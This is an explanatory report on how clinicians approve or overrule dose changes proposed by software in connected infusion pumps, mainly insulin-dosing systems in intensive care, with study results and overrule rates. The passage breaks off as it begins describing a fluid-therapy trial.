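# Clinician approval of algorithm-proposed dose changes in connected infusion pumps

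## How connected infusion pumps receive and carry out dose changes

An infusion pump delivers fluid into a patient's body at a controlled rate, most often through a vein. The fluid may be salt water, liquid nutrition or a drug such as insulin, an antibiotic or an opioid. More than 70% of hospital patients receive an intravenous infusion, according to *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026), the record of an expert panel from US and Canadian hospitals. A connected infusion pump also exchanges data or instructions with other devices, a hospital record system or a remote server. This allows software to calculate a new dose from the patient's measurements and either propose it to a clinician or change the pump's rate directly. Hospitals have several ways of putting a nurse or physician in charge of such changes,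 which differ mainly in what the clinician approves and what the patient receives while approval is pending.

### Pumps and the drugs they carry

A syringe pump uses a piston to empty a syringe at a set speed. A peristaltic pump uses rollers to squeeze flexible tubing and push the fluid along. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *What Is an Infusion Pump?*, also lists multi-channel pumps, which run several fluids at different rates, and insulin pumps, which people with diabetes often use at home.

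Before the 1970s, infusions usually ran by gravity without a pump, and a nurse regulated the drip by hand. The first pumps accepted only a rate in milliliters per hour, according to *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, and could not distinguish a sensible rate from a lethal one. Toward the end of the 20th century, manufacturers added a drug library, the hospital's own list of drugs, concentrations and dose limits, which the pump stores and checks entries against. Pumps with this feature are called "smart pumps", and nearly all US hospitals now use them, according to *Guidelines for Optimizing Safe Implementation and Use of Smart Infusion Pumps* (2020) from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP). Far fewer hospitals link their pumps to the record system; Mamdani and colleagues put the share at 9% to 15% of US hospitals as of 2021.

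With some drugs, even a small error in the infusion rate can cause harm. *The Impact of Smart Pump Interoperability on Errors in Intravenous Infusion Administrations* (Skog, Rafie and colleagues, 2022) used an ISMP list to class eight kinds of infusion as high-risk: heart rhythm drugs, anticoagulants, electrolytes such as potassium, insulin, muscle-paralyzing drugs, opioids, vasopressors (which raise blood pressure) and intravenous nutrition.

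How long a pump can safely stay at an outdated rate while someone decides on the next one depends a great deal on the drug. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, acts within a minute or two and wears off about as quickly, so a patient in shock can lose blood pressure within minutes if the rate is too low. Potassium that runs in too fast can stop the heart. Opioids and paralyzing drugs can stop the breathing of a patient who is not on a ventilator. Insulin is slower, usually taking tens of minutes or more to bring blood sugar dangerously low, and bleeding from an error with the anticoagulant heparin may take hours to appear.

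### From a dose to a pump rate

Physicians order many of these drugs by body weight, but the pump moves a volume per hour. The conversion is:

rate (ml/h) = dose (mcg/kg/min) × weight (kg) × 60 ÷ concentration (mcg/ml)

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, gives a sample order in its guidance *Medication Administration*: start at 10 mcg/kg/min, change by 5 mcg/kg/min every 5 minutes until the patient responds as desired, and do not exceed 60 mcg/kg/min. Suppose the patient weighs 80 kg and the drug comes at 10 mg/ml, the usual strength of the sedative propofol. The starting dose is then 10 × 80 = 800 mcg per minute, or 48 mg per hour, so the pump must run at 4.8 ml/h. Each step changes the rate by 2.4 ml/h, and the maximum rate is 28.8 ml/h.

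A slipped decimal point would turn 4.8 into 48 ml/h, which is 100 mcg/kg/min and well over the ceiling, so a dose limit would probably catch it. A wrong weight is harder to detect. If the nurse enters 176, the patient's weight in pounds, the pump runs at about 10.6 ml/h, more than double the intended dose. Its screen still shows 10 mcg/kg/min, so no limit on the dose per kilogram can catch the error. Slips of this general kind are not rare. In an ISMP survey that Skog and colleagues cite, 12% of frontline nurses reported confusion between dose and rate during programming, and 5% reported a missing decimal point.

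### From the order to the vein

A dose change ordinarily starts with an order from a physician or another licensed practitioner. For a drug that needs titration (repeated dose adjustment based on the patient's response), the Joint Commission requires the drug's name and route, a starting rate, the size of each step, the shortest interval between steps, a maximum, and an objective endpoint such as a sedation score. The endpoint may be in a separate order. American Nurse (2022) reported that Overton Brooks Veterans Affairs Medical Center reviewed charts in its critical care unit and found physicians' orders without a starting dose or without the size or frequency of the steps.

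A pharmacist reviews the order next. In the procedure that American Nurse describes, the pharmacist stops an incomplete order and contacts the prescriber. The nurse then hangs the bag or loads the syringe, selects the drug in the pump's library, and enters the patient's weight and the dose. The pump compares the entry with the library and raises an alert if the dose crosses a soft or hard limit. The nurse may override the alert and proceed if the limit is soft, but not if it is hard. When the nurse presses start, the motor turns. During delivery, the pump sounds an alarm for problems such as air or a blockage in the tubing.

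The library check applies only when the nurse uses the library. Pumps also have a basic mode, which has no dose limits and does not show the drug's name. Schnock, Dykes and Albert (2017), in *The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps*, observed nurses at work and found at least one error in 60% of infusions. The most common errors were wrong rates and workarounds such as bypassing the smart pump. Harm was rare, so the 60% is a better measure of how often practice departs from the order than of how often patients are injured.

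For titrated drugs, dose changes continue after the first delivery. The nurse checks the patient, changes the rate, waits and checks again. Under the sample order above, a nurse could raise the rate from 10 to 60 mcg/kg/min in ten steps over 50 minutes without going back to the physician. *Proper Titration Orders Are Essential for Patient Safety*, a commentary by Baker, Campbell and Petrovic that sets out the Joint Commission's case, describes titrated infusions as particularly prone to errors, which have worse consequences than other medication errors. The most frequent fault is a missing limit, or a failure to keep to one.

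### Who may titrate

A nurse who increases a vasopressor dose is carrying out a decision that a physician has made in outline. The authority can come from an order for one patient or from a standing order, a set of instructions that the hospital approves in advance for any patient who meets its conditions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a US hospital may use standing orders and protocols only if its medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leadership approve them and review them regularly, and if they agree with nationally recognized, evidence-based guidelines. The ordering practitioner, or another practitioner whom the rules allow, must also promptly date, time and sign the order in the patient's record, so having a protocol on file is not enough to authorize treatment for a particular patient.

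State law and hospital policy determine who may then operate the pump. The Joint Commission's *Requirement Revisions Related to NFPA Codes and CMS CoPs* (2026) allows nurses or other personnel to give drugs, or supervise their administration, where those rules permit it. In intensive care, a registered nurse generally does this. According to American Nurse, the registered nurse may not delegate titration to a licensed practical nurse, who has shorter training.

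How much judgment registered nurses may use in titration is disputed. Nurses had long done this work, and a critical account in American Nurse says the Joint Commission's tighter 2017 standards moved autonomy from nurses to prescribers. The Joint Commission says it wants to spare nurses dosing decisions that may fall outside their legal scope of practice, though it permits orders that give a range for the starting rate, the dose increment or the interval. Hospitals still do not always give drugs as ordered. *Accreditation 360* (2025), a Joint Commission training session for hospitals, lists this failure as the most common medication finding from hospital surveys, with 720 instances, followed by failure to clarify a doubtful order, with 223.

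### Autoprogramming

Autoprogramming removes most of the typing. The physician still enters the order in the record system, and the pharmacist still checks it. At the bedside, the nurse scans barcodes to match the patient, drug and pump, and the record system sends the ordered settings to the pump. The nurse must check the drug name, rate, volume and concentration on the screen and accept them before the infusion can begin. The pump also sends back data on what it has delivered, and the nurse reviews and signs the entry before it joins the record.

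Infection Control Today, a trade publication, calls autoprogramming a "closed-loop" system because information runs from the record to the pump and back. Closed-loop control is different because the software measures the patient, which autoprogramming does not do, and changes the pump's rate itself within limits a clinician has set.

Skog and colleagues studied the effect of linking infusion pumps to the record system in three community hospitals in San Diego. Two pharmacists and a clinical nurse specialist spent two days at each hospital in the summer of 2017, before the pumps were linked, and two more days about a year later. They compared the drug, dose and rate on each pump with the order, and inspected the labels.

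| Errors | Before: 350 infusions | After: 367 infusions | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 401 (114.6 per 100) | 354 (96.5 per 100) | 0.02 |
| Labeling errors | 239 (68.3) | 220 (59.9) | 0.16 |
| Administration errors | 144 (41.1) | 119 (32.4) | 0.12 |
| Wrong rate (an administration error) | 13 (3.7) | 10 (2.7) | 0.46 |
| Wrong dose (an administration error) | 8 (2.3) | 6 (1.6) | 0.53 |
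| Errors with high-risk drugs | 45 (12.8) | 25 (6.8) | 0.01 |

Errors of all kinds fell by 16% with the link, and more than half of them concerned labels. Skog and colleagues conclude that the link cut administration errors by 16%, but those errors, the study's primary outcome, fell by 21% per infusion, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. The drop in errors with high-risk drugs is more encouraging, although it was a secondary outcome. The share of continuous drug infusions with errors also fell, from 36% (44 of 123) to 24% (22 of 92).

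A second comparison makes autoprogramming look safer than the evidence supports. After the change, manual programming accounted for 115 administration and documentation errors and autoprogramming for 34, even though nurses had autoprogrammed 256 of the 367 infusions (70%, although the article's text gives 83%). But 46 of the 115 were drugs that nobody had given, and another 17 were cases of bypassing the drug library, which is close to a definition of manual programming. Comparing wrong infusion rates is fairer. Each group had five, or 4.5 per 100 manual infusions and 2.0 per 100 autoprogrammed ones. This difference also favors autoprogramming, but it is based on only ten errors.

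The observers knew which infusions were autoprogrammed, and Becton, Dickinson and Company, a pump manufacturer, paid for the study. The evidence elsewhere is not much stronger. Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, found five eligible studies of links between pumps and records in searches that ran to July 2024. All five were before-and-after comparisons without a control group, and the reviewers judged every one to be at serious risk of bias. Autoprogramming probably prevents some errors, but how many is unknown.

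A more basic limitation for dose changes is that autoprogramming in the San Diego hospitals covered only the start of an infusion. Nurses entered later titrations and extra doses by hand. Under the sample order, the link would send the initial rate of 4.8 ml/h, and the nurse would key in each of the ten possible later steps.

### When software calculates the dose

Autoprogramming transmits a dose order that a physician has chosen, and the nurse confirms the pump setting by comparing it with that order. If the order works out at 4.8 ml/h and the pump shows 4.8 ml/h, the setting is right. When an algorithm proposes the dose, there is no physician's order to compare it with. The clinician has to judge whether the dose suits the patient, often from the same measurements that the software used, because a proposal can be transmitted correctly and still be wrong for the patient.

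General-purpose hospital pumps do not yet appear to make such calculations themselves. In March 2026, the panel of Mamdani and colleagues knew of no artificial intelligence algorithm in any smart pump, though it treated automated insulin delivery as a separate technology. The panel wanted pumps to recommend treatments in real time, with clinicians approving or rejecting the recommendations. Dose-calculating software does run on bedside computers, in record systems and in wearable insulin pumps, and clinicians supervise it in three main ways.

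In a confirm-before-change system, the pump keeps its current rate until a clinician accepts the proposed one. Suppose an 80 kg patient is receiving 4.8 ml/h and the software calculates 7.2 ml/h. The clinician sees the proposed rate, usually beside the current one and the measurement that prompted the change, and can accept, reject or alter it. In intensive care this clinician is typically a nurse acting under a physician's order to use the software, while in the operating room it may be the physician. After acceptance, either the system sends the new rate to the pump or the clinician types it in, which brings back the risk of a keying error.

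Keeping the old rate until a nurse approves the change is often the cautious default. But if the nurse is busy with another patient for 20 minutes, this patient receives 16 mg of the drug when the proposed rate would have delivered 24 mg. If the proposal is to cut the rate, the patient is overdosed until the nurse approves it.

Closed-loop control removes that wait. A clinician sets a target, such as a blood pressure range, and limits on the dose, then starts the system. The software then measures, calculates and changes the rate on its own. If it recalculates every five minutes, it can make 288 changes a day, too many for a nurse to sensibly confirm one at a time. The clinician sees the measurement, the current rate and any alarms, and can change the target, pause the system or take over by hand. If the sensor, algorithm or connection fails, the pump enters a preset fallback mode, such as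 a fixed rate.

Closed-loop control resembles the titration orders that hospitals already use. In a titration order, the physician sets a target, a step, an interval and a maximum, and leaves the individual changes to a nurse. Under closed-loop control, software makes those changes and the nurse monitors them.

Periodic review is slower and is mainly used for insulin pumps that people wear at home. The software analyzes days or weeks of glucose readings and insulin doses and proposes new settings, such as a different background rate for the early morning. A physician or another diabetes clinician, who may be far away, sees the old and new settings with a summary of the data, then approves, edits or rejects the new ones. Meanwhile, the pump runs on the old settings, possibly for days. The approved settings then go to the patient or a parent, who may have to enter them into the pump.

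A single device can combine two of these arrangements. Many wearable insulin pumps adjust delivery every few minutes under closed-loop control, using settings that a clinician reviews every few weeks or months. The arrangement also affects what researchers can measure. Where a clinician answers each proposal, researchers can compute an acceptance rate, the share of proposals that clinicians carry out unchanged. Closed-loop control has no acceptance rate for individual changes in delivery because nobody is asked to approve them, so researchers instead measure how long the patient stayed within the target range and how often a clinician stepped in.

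## Nurse confirmation of each proposed insulin rate in intensive care

The stress of critical illness often raises blood glucose, even in patients who have never had diabetes. Intensive care units treat this with a continuous infusion of insulin. The right rate can change within hours as the illness develops or as staff change the patient's feeding or steroids. High glucose is associated with worse outcomes, while too much insulin causes hypoglycemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to seizures, coma or death. In some units, software proposes each new insulin rate and a nurse confirms it.

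Clinicians still disagree about how low the glucose target should be. A 2001 trial in Leuven, Belgium, found that surgical patients were more likely to survive when staff aimed for 4.4 to 6.1 mmol/L (80 to 110 mg/dL). Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues (2017), in *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients*, report that large multicenter trials did not reproduce this benefit, and that deaths rose with tight control in one of them, NICE-SUGAR. Hypoglycemia is a likely reason. When a unit in Oslo adopted the Leuven range with a pocket-sized paper protocol, the share of patients with severe hypoglycemia (glucose below 2.2 mmol/L, or 40 mg/dL) rose from 2.4% (12 of 494) to 8.9% (40 of 448), according to *Nurse-led implementation of an insulin-infusion protocol in a general intensive care unit* (Alm-Kruse, Bull and Laake, 2008).

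Software can take more into account than a pocket card, including changes in feeding, and many units now accept a wider glucose range.

### One cycle of Space GlucoseControl

Space GlucoseControl, from the German manufacturer B. Braun, has one pump for insulin and two for nutrition, which patients may receive through a tube into the gut or through a vein. A docking station connects the pumps to a touchscreen and to a module that runs the dosing algorithm. Amrein, Kachel and colleagues (2014), in *Glucose control in intensive care*, and Blaha, Barteczko-Grajek and colleagues (2016), in *Space GlucoseControl system for blood glucose control in intensive care patients*, describe how it works:

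1. An alarm sounds when the next blood sample is due.
2. The nurse takes the sample, measures the glucose and enters the result on the touchscreen.
3. The software compares the result with the range it had predicted. If the result falls outside that range, a plausibility warning asks the nurse to confirm the number and may recommend a second measurement.
4. The algorithm calculates a new insulin rate, using the feeding rates that it receives directly from the nutrition pumps.
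5. The screen shows the proposed rate and a time for the next sample, normally between 30 minutes and 4 hours away.
6. The nurse confirms the proposed rate or sets a different one.
7. The system sets the confirmed rate at the insulin pump.

Nobody has to type the accepted rate into the pump, but someone still has to type in the glucose result in step 2. Blaha and colleagues cite a study by Campion and colleagues in which more than 5% of the glucose values entered into a computerized protocol did not match the analyzer's. A falsely high value is more dangerous than a falsely low one because it leads to a higher insulin rate than the patient needs.

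The plausibility warning gives some protection. In the Blaha study, it appeared for 1,176 of 29,575 entries (4%), 591 of them unexpectedly low and 585 unexpectedly high. With a sample every two hours, that is about one warning per patient every two days. Blaha and colleagues do not report how many warnings came from wrong entries and how many from real changes in the patient. A typing error that stays inside the predicted range would raise no warning.

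The algorithm also recalculates the insulin rate when feeding changes, without a new blood sample. This is valuable because one of the most common causes of severe hypoglycemia in intensive care is reducing or stopping a patient's feeding while leaving the insulin running. Even then, a nurse has to confirm the lower rate before it takes effect.

### How the algorithm arrives at a rate

The algorithm is called enhanced Model Predictive Control, or eMPC. Model predictive control is an engineering method that uses a mathematical model to forecast the effects of possible actions, selects the best one, and repeats this with each new measurement. In eMPC, the model describes how carbohydrate raises a patient's blood glucose and how insulin lowers it. Its inputs are the patient's body weight, the glucose readings, the insulin already given, and the carbohydrate from both kinds of feeding.

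The main unknown is insulin sensitivity, which is how strongly a given amount of insulin lowers glucose in this patient. The algorithm estimates it from the patient's response so far. Suppose the forecast was 7.0 mmol/L and the nurse enters a reading of 8.0, although neither the feeding nor the insulin has changed. The algorithm lowers its estimate of insulin sensitivity and proposes a higher rate to bring glucose back to the target. If the reading is 6.0 instead, the algorithm raises the estimate and proposes a lower rate.

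The second output, the time of the next blood sample, is later when the patient's glucose has followed the forecasts more closely. In the Blaha study, the proposed interval between samples averaged two hours. About 47% of the intervals were between 30 and 90 minutes, and 18% were longer than three and a half hours.

The inputs that Amrein and colleagues list for eMPC do not include steroids, which raise blood glucose, so eMPC can respond to them only after they have affected a reading. LOGIC-Insulin, a program from Leuven that Dubois and colleagues tested, does account for steroids, but any such list has gaps. In the Amrein study, one patient's glucose reached 33 mmol/L after a concentrated glucose injection, an emergency treatment for high potassium. A nurse at the bedside would know why the glucose had jumped and could expect it to fall again, which is one of the better arguments for asking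 a nurse before the rate changes.

### Results in the Amrein and Blaha studies

Amrein and colleagues tested the device in 2010 and 2011 on 40 patients in medical intensive care, 20 in Graz, Austria, and 20 in Zurich, Switzerland. The target blood glucose was 4.4 to 8.3 mmol/L (about 80 to 150 mg/dL). On average, patients spent 88.3% of the time in that range. One patient had severe hypoglycemia. The study had no control group, and at least one author was affiliated with B. Braun.

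Blaha and colleagues observed 508 patients between 2011 and 2013 at 17 centers in nine European countries. All the centers already used the device routinely. The median patient spent 83.0% of the time in the same range. Four patients (0.8%) had severe hypoglycemia, and seven who started with high glucose never reached the target. The article reports time in range as 88% in both studies, but for its own patients that figure covers only the period after they first reached the range. This study had no control group either. Its severe hypoglycemia rate was far below the 5% to 17% in the large trials of tight control, but many of those trials aimed for a much lower glucose, which makes hypoglycemia more likely.

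Nurses in both studies generally found the device useful but laborious. Of the 170 nurses who answered the Blaha questionnaire, 74% thought it controlled glucose more effectively than their normal practice and 81% felt confident using it. But 60% said it increased their workload, 31% said it did so slightly, and 3% reported a decrease. Amrein and colleagues attribute the extra work to frequent sampling and documentation. If they are right, removing the confirmation step would save nurses little time as long as they still had to draw blood every two hours.

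The two hospitals in the Amrein study disagreed sharply. Patients in Zurich spent 93.1% of the time in range against 83.4% in Graz, yet nurses in Zurich liked the device much less:

| Nurses' answers | Graz (33 nurses) | Zurich (18 nurses) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced their workload | 11 (33%) | 1 (6%) |
| Felt confident using it | 29 (88%) | 6 (33%) |
| Trusted it completely | 21 (64%) | 2 (11%) |
| Favored routine use | 23 (70%) | 2 (11%) |

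Every participating nurse in Graz had practiced one-to-one on virtual patients, and the unit already used B. Braun pumps. In Zurich, the pumps were new to the regular staff. A dedicated study nurse ran the device during the day and briefly trained them to use it at other times. The Zurich glucose results are therefore partly due to a specialist whom an ordinary unit would not have. They also show that nurses can get good results from a device they do not trust, at least for the length of a trial.

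### A falling glucose that never reached the algorithm

The one case of severe hypoglycemia in the Amrein study involved a patient whose glucose had been mostly in range for three days. At a reading of 6.5 mmol/L, Space GlucoseControl proposed continuing insulin at 6.4 units per hour and sampling again in four hours. After 90 minutes, a nurse who felt uneasy measured the glucose and found 4.5 mmol/L, but did not enter the result, and the insulin continued at the same rate. At the scheduled time, the glucose was 2.1 mmol/L.

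The failure occurred when the glucose value was due to be entered. The algorithm never received the 4.5, so it made no new proposal for the nurse to confirm or reject. Amrein and colleagues think that eMPC would almost certainly have advised stopping the insulin if it had received the reading. Instead, the pump delivered another 16 units over the next two and a half hours, at a rate that had been reasonable for the earlier reading.

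This is understandable, because a glucose of 4.5 mmol/L was still just inside the target range. The danger was the fall of 2.0 mmol/L in 90 minutes, which is harder to notice than a number outside the limits. The nurse could also have reduced the insulin without consulting the algorithm, but apparently did not. Amrein and colleagues recommend more training. A glucose meter that sent every result straight to the device would be more dependable, since it would not rely on an uneasy nurse remembering to enter them.

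Amrein and colleagues mainly blame the four-hour interval, and evidence from other units supports them. The Oslo nurses also found four hours too long after a normal reading. *Computerized intensive insulin dosing can mitigate hypoglycemia and achieve tight glycemic control*, a study of software that relied on hourly measurements, found that delays of more than 12 minutes in repeating a measurement contributed to 67% of hypoglycemic events. The proposed sampling time deserves as much scrutiny as the proposed rate, because it determines how long a mistake can continue before anyone can correct it.

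### How often nurses overrule

Nurses in the Amrein study overruled 59 of 3,285 proposals (1.8%), 54 of them downward and 5 upward. Their rates differed from the proposed ones by 0.1 to 18 units per hour. Some nurses gave no insulin when the proposal was only 0.6 units per hour, and some gave 5 units per hour when it was 15. Others felt uneasy with the proposed rate. In the Blaha study, nurses and other staff rejected 118 of 30,332 proposals (0.4%), lowering the rate 75 times and raising it 43 times.

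Dubois and colleagues' LOGIC-2 trial randomly assigned 1,550 patients in Leuven and Hasselt, Belgium, and Amsterdam, the Netherlands, either to LOGIC-Insulin or to nurses who adjusted insulin under local guidelines. LOGIC-Insulin software proposes an insulin rate and a sampling time, and the bedside nurse must confirm or overrule the proposal. *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges*, the protocol of a later trial that used the same software, allows either the nurse or the physician to overrule it.

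The LOGIC-2 nurses overruled their software far less often than nurses in a small pilot in Liège, Belgium, described in *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control* (Penning, Le Compte and colleagues, 2012). The Liège software, STAR, forecasts a range of glucose results for each possible insulin rate from zero to 6 units per hour. It discards any rate with more than a 5% chance of taking glucose below 90 mg/dL. From the rest, it selects the rate that best fits the target band of 100 to 140 mg/dL, to run for two or three hours, and the nurse then sets the pump.

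| Study | Patients given proposals | Proposals | Overruled | Rate lowered | Rate raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amrein and colleagues | 40 | 3,285 | 59 (1.8%) | 54 | 5 |
| Blaha and colleagues | 508 | 30,332 | 118 (0.4%) | 75 | 43 |
| Dubois and colleagues | 777 | 20,932 | 387 (1.8%) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Penning and colleagues | 9 | 91 | 23 (25%) | 15 | 8 |

Nurses overruled 23 of the 91 proposals listed in Penning and colleagues' patient-by-patient table, or about a quarter. Penning and colleagues report a rate of 12% because they divided 23 by 194, which is the number of hours the trial lasted.

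The Liège nurses were new to the software, and each patient's trial lasted only a day. Penning and colleagues noticed that nurses had some distrust of the software, especially its longer intervals, and were reluctant to give more than 3 units per hour. Two of the nine patients accounted for 14 of the 23 overrules, so the 25% may reflect a few nurses or a few difficult hours more than it reflects STAR. When the software offered a choice between two and three hours until the next sample, nurses chose two hours in 11 of 16 cases. Penning and colleagues count this as a missed chance to reduce workload, but given what happened in the Amrein case, it could also be good judgment.

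The very low rate in the Blaha study probably reflects a selection effect. Only units that already used Space GlucoseControl could take part, and a unit whose nurses kept rejecting its proposals would probably have stopped using it. Blaha and colleagues cite earlier studies of other protocols, including a 2011 study by Campion and colleagues, in which nurses departed from the recommended dose 2% to 23% of the time.

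These percentages also leave out periods when staff did not use the software. In LOGIC-2, 80 of the 777 patients in the software group (10.3%) had such a period lasting more than eight hours. Nurses had no proposals to reject during those hours, so the non-use does not lower the acceptance rate. The acceptance rate also does not show how carefully nurses checked the proposals they accepted.

### Whether overruling helps

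The best reason for a nurse to overrule a proposed rate is having information that the software lacks. *Patterns of noncompliance with recommendations from a computerized insulin protocol* (Sward, 2007) analyzed the reasons nurses typed in when they declined proposals from the eProtocol-insulin program. Over two years, nurses declined less than 6% of proposals. They based 49.2% of these refusals on patient data, such as a trend over a longer period. In 27.3% the nurse disagreed with the program's rules, and in 12.3% something prevented the nurse from complying.

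Sward found that patients went through events the rules did not cover, which nurses seemed to regard as safety problems. No refusal in the analysis came from the nurse's attitude or from poor usability. That finding deserves some skepticism, since a nurse is unlikely to write in a patient's record that she distrusts the program. The nurses also said they wanted to get explanations on demand and to keep the ability to decline.

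The results of LOGIC-2 were much less favorable. Dubois and colleagues counted 240 minor overrules, which changed the rate by less than 1 unit per hour, and 147 major ones, which changed it by at least 1 unit per hour. They classed only 14 of the major overrules (9.5%) as "justified", and only two of those were to avoid hypoglycemia.

The article does not define "justified" or explain who decided. If experts reviewed each case and found that the nurse had a good clinical reason in only 14, then more than 90% of the major overrules were poor decisions, which would be strong evidence against overruling. If "justified" means that the nurse recorded a reason, the figure mainly measures how often busy nurses fill in an optional field and is almost no evidence against overruling. Without the definition, we cannot conclude much from the 9.5%.

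The trial's main results are more reliable. Nurses controlled glucose better with the software's proposals, with the median patient spending 67.0% of the time in the target range, against 47.1% when nurses chose the rate themselves. Severe hypoglycemia was about equally common in the two groups (0.9% and 1.2% of patients), as were deaths within 90 days (11.5% and 11.7%). The software group needed more blood tests, about ten a day instead of eight. A nurse who overruled every proposal would presumably lose the improvement in glucose control, but the trial cannot show whether nurses were right to overrule the 1.8% of proposals that they did.

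A preference for less insulin would explain why most overrules in the Amrein, Blaha and Liège studies were downward. Before the Oslo unit introduced its protocol, its nurses kept glucose toward the top of the permitted range because they feared severe hypoglycemia. In Amsterdam, where the LOGIC-2 target was 90 to 145 mg/dL, patients whose nurses worked without the software averaged 150 mg/dL, compared with 134 in the software group. The Amsterdam nurses also overruled proposals more often than those in the other two hospitals. Preferring less insulin is defensible because somewhat high glucose for two hours usually does little damage, and the nurse can raise the rate after the next sample, while severe hypoglycemia can cause lasting harm.

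Raising a proposed rate is harder to defend as caution than lowering it. Increases made up 36% of the overrules in the Blaha study. In Liège, five of the eight increases gave the patient 0.5 or 1 unit of insulin per hour when STAR had proposed none. One of those five was for the patient who had the lowest glucose reading of the trial, 70 mg/dL, but Penning and colleagues do not report whether the increase came before or after that reading. They suspect that departing from STAR's proposals did not improve glucose control.

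None of these four studies compared glucose after an overruled proposal with glucose after a similar accepted one. Blaha and colleagues collected the reasons for overruling, but their article does not report them. Amrein and colleagues argue from their severe case that the ability to overrule may be crucial. The case is odd evidence for this, because the nurse did not overrule anything, and entering the reading would probably have been enough. The cases Sward describes are stronger evidence for keeping the option, because in them something had happened to the patient that the software could not take into account.

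### Errors in simulated cases

Software has a clearer advantage in arithmetic. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *New Automated Insulin Infusion System May Potentially Reduce Medical Errors, Improve Care* (2021) describes a test of Smart Agent, which connects the hospital record to the infusion pump and calculates the insulin dose. Under the hospital's usual procedure, a nurse looks up the glucose in the record every hour and works out the new rate by hand, a second nurse checks the calculation, and the first nurse programs the pump.

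In 2018, twenty critical care nurses each worked through 12 simulated cases, doing some manually and others with Smart Agent, an automated system. They made 20 calculation errors in the manual cases, a rate of 16.6%, and none in the 120 cases with Smart Agent. They finished an average of 29 seconds faster with Smart Agent. Fifteen of the 20 considered it safer, and after using it at least twice, the nurses trusted it more than their own calculations.

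An earlier simulation at the University of Maryland Medical Center had a similar result. MDedge reported that 51 intensive care nurses each worked through seven cases with a paper protocol and again with a computer version. They made 82 dosing errors in 357 answers with the paper protocol and four in 357 with the computer version, and one nurse seems to have made all four.

Both experiments show that software spares nurses a calculation that people often get wrong. Johns Hopkins Medicine mentions no cases in which Smart Agent proposed a wrong dose, so the zero errors do not show that nurses would have caught one. Nurses' growing trust could make them less likely to do so. A nurse who has stopped doing the calculation has less to compare the proposal with, and that calculation is what the second nurse checked in the manual procedure.

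### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

*Computerized intravenous insulin algorithm virtually eliminates severe hypoglycemia across 19 hospitals* (Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine, 2026) reported on EndoTool IV, an insulin-dosing program from Monarch Medical Technologies. Nineteen hospitals in the Advocate Health system in the United States used it to treat 17,838 patients between January 2023 and December 2025. The program takes data from the hospital record, estimates the patient's insulin sensitivity and the insulin still active in the body, and calculates an infusion rate. It also recommends carbohydrate when it predicts a glucose below 70 mg/dL.

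With the software, 16 of 362,901 glucose readings (about 0.004%) were below 40 mg/dL, compared with 0.23% under the earlier paper protocol. This was a retrospective before-and-after comparison, so other improvements in care may have contributed. Counting readings instead of patients can also make software that calls for more frequent tests look better, because the extra normal readings reduce the percentage that are low, but that could hardly explain a fiftyfold difference. By contrast, severe hypoglycemia did not clearly differ between the groups in the randomized LOGIC-2 trial, where the comparison group's rate was already low and left the software little room to improve on it.

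The US company Glytec sells a competing program, Glucommander. Its leaflet *Glucose control in the hospital just got smarter* (2025) offers the program as a replacement for complicated intravenous insulin protocols. Computer-guided dosing was already well established by the time of Umpierrez, Rushakoff and colleagues' meeting report, *Hospital Diabetes Meeting 2020*. In a session at that meeting sponsored by Glytec, speakers from the hospital groups AdventHealth and CHI Franciscan described fewer cases of hypoglycemia after introducing glucose-management software along with staff training and other changes.

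According to Healthcare in Europe, Anadolu Medical Center in Turkey uses an application built in-house for insulin infusions, with human oversight at every step. Staff still double-check high-risk drugs as usual, and they have a backup protocol for when the system is down. The application has no CE mark, which shows that a product meets European requirements, and the hospital would have to classify it as a medical device before anyone else could use it.

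The Blaha data on Space GlucoseControl end in July 2013, so they cannot show whether hospitals still use it. Its continued use matters because the device logs every proposal and every refusal, while publications on the American programs tend to concentrate on glucose results. The Advocate Health report gives no acceptance rate. *Electronic Glycemic Management Systems Versus Conventional Insulin Infusion Protocols in Diabetic Ketoacidosis*, a review of software for a dangerous complication of diabetes, lists three studies from 2018 to 2021 that also omitted how often staff followed the protocol. The programs with the most patients therefore have the least published information about the nurse's part in each dose change.

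## Physician approval of each proposed fluid dose

Patients can run short of circulating fluid during major surgery, after severe burns and in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians replace it through a vein, usually with a salt solution. Too little fluid leaves the organs short of blood, while too much leaks into the tissues and can swell the lungs, gut or limbs. Software can propose when to give fluid and how much. A physician decides whether to follow the proposal in the operating room, and a nurse or physician decides in burn units. These decisions are harder to judge afterward than decisions about insulin, because fluid treatment has no single measurement comparable to blood glucose.

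### What the algorithm predicts

In surgery, the decision is usually whether to give a bolus, a small volume of fluid over a few minutes. A bolus helps if it makes the heart pump more blood. Extra fluid stretches the heart muscle, which makes it pump harder, but beyond a certain point more fluid causes swelling and adds little blood flow. Two patients with the same blood pressure can respond quite differently to a bolus.

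Physicians are poor at telling such patients apart. *A Pilot Study Assessing a Closed-Loop System for Goal-Directed Fluid Therapy* (Gricourt, Prin Derre and colleagues, 2022) puts their ability to predict the response from clinical signs at about 50%. Monitors can help because each breath from a ventilator briefly changes how much blood returns to the heart, and if the heart is underfilled, the strength of the pulse rises and falls noticeably with the breathing. Gricourt and colleagues took a variation below 13% to mean that the heart had enough fluid.

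Hospitals have protocols based on such measurements, but anesthesiologists often do not follow them. A review, *Hydroxyethyl starch for perioperative goal-directed fluid therapy in 2020*, reports compliance of 62% to 87% even under ideal study conditions. The protocols require frequent checks by anesthesiologists who are already busy, which is a good reason to have software do the checking.

### The Gricourt trial

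The algorithm in the trial dates back to Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of a novel closed-loop fluid-administration system based on dynamic predictors*, who tested it on simulated patients. Its designers meant it to give fluid without case-by-case approval. Gricourt and colleagues instead had a physician check every bolus. Their patients were having major abdominal surgery at two French university hospitals, in Nîmes and Montpellier. Each cycle worked as follows:

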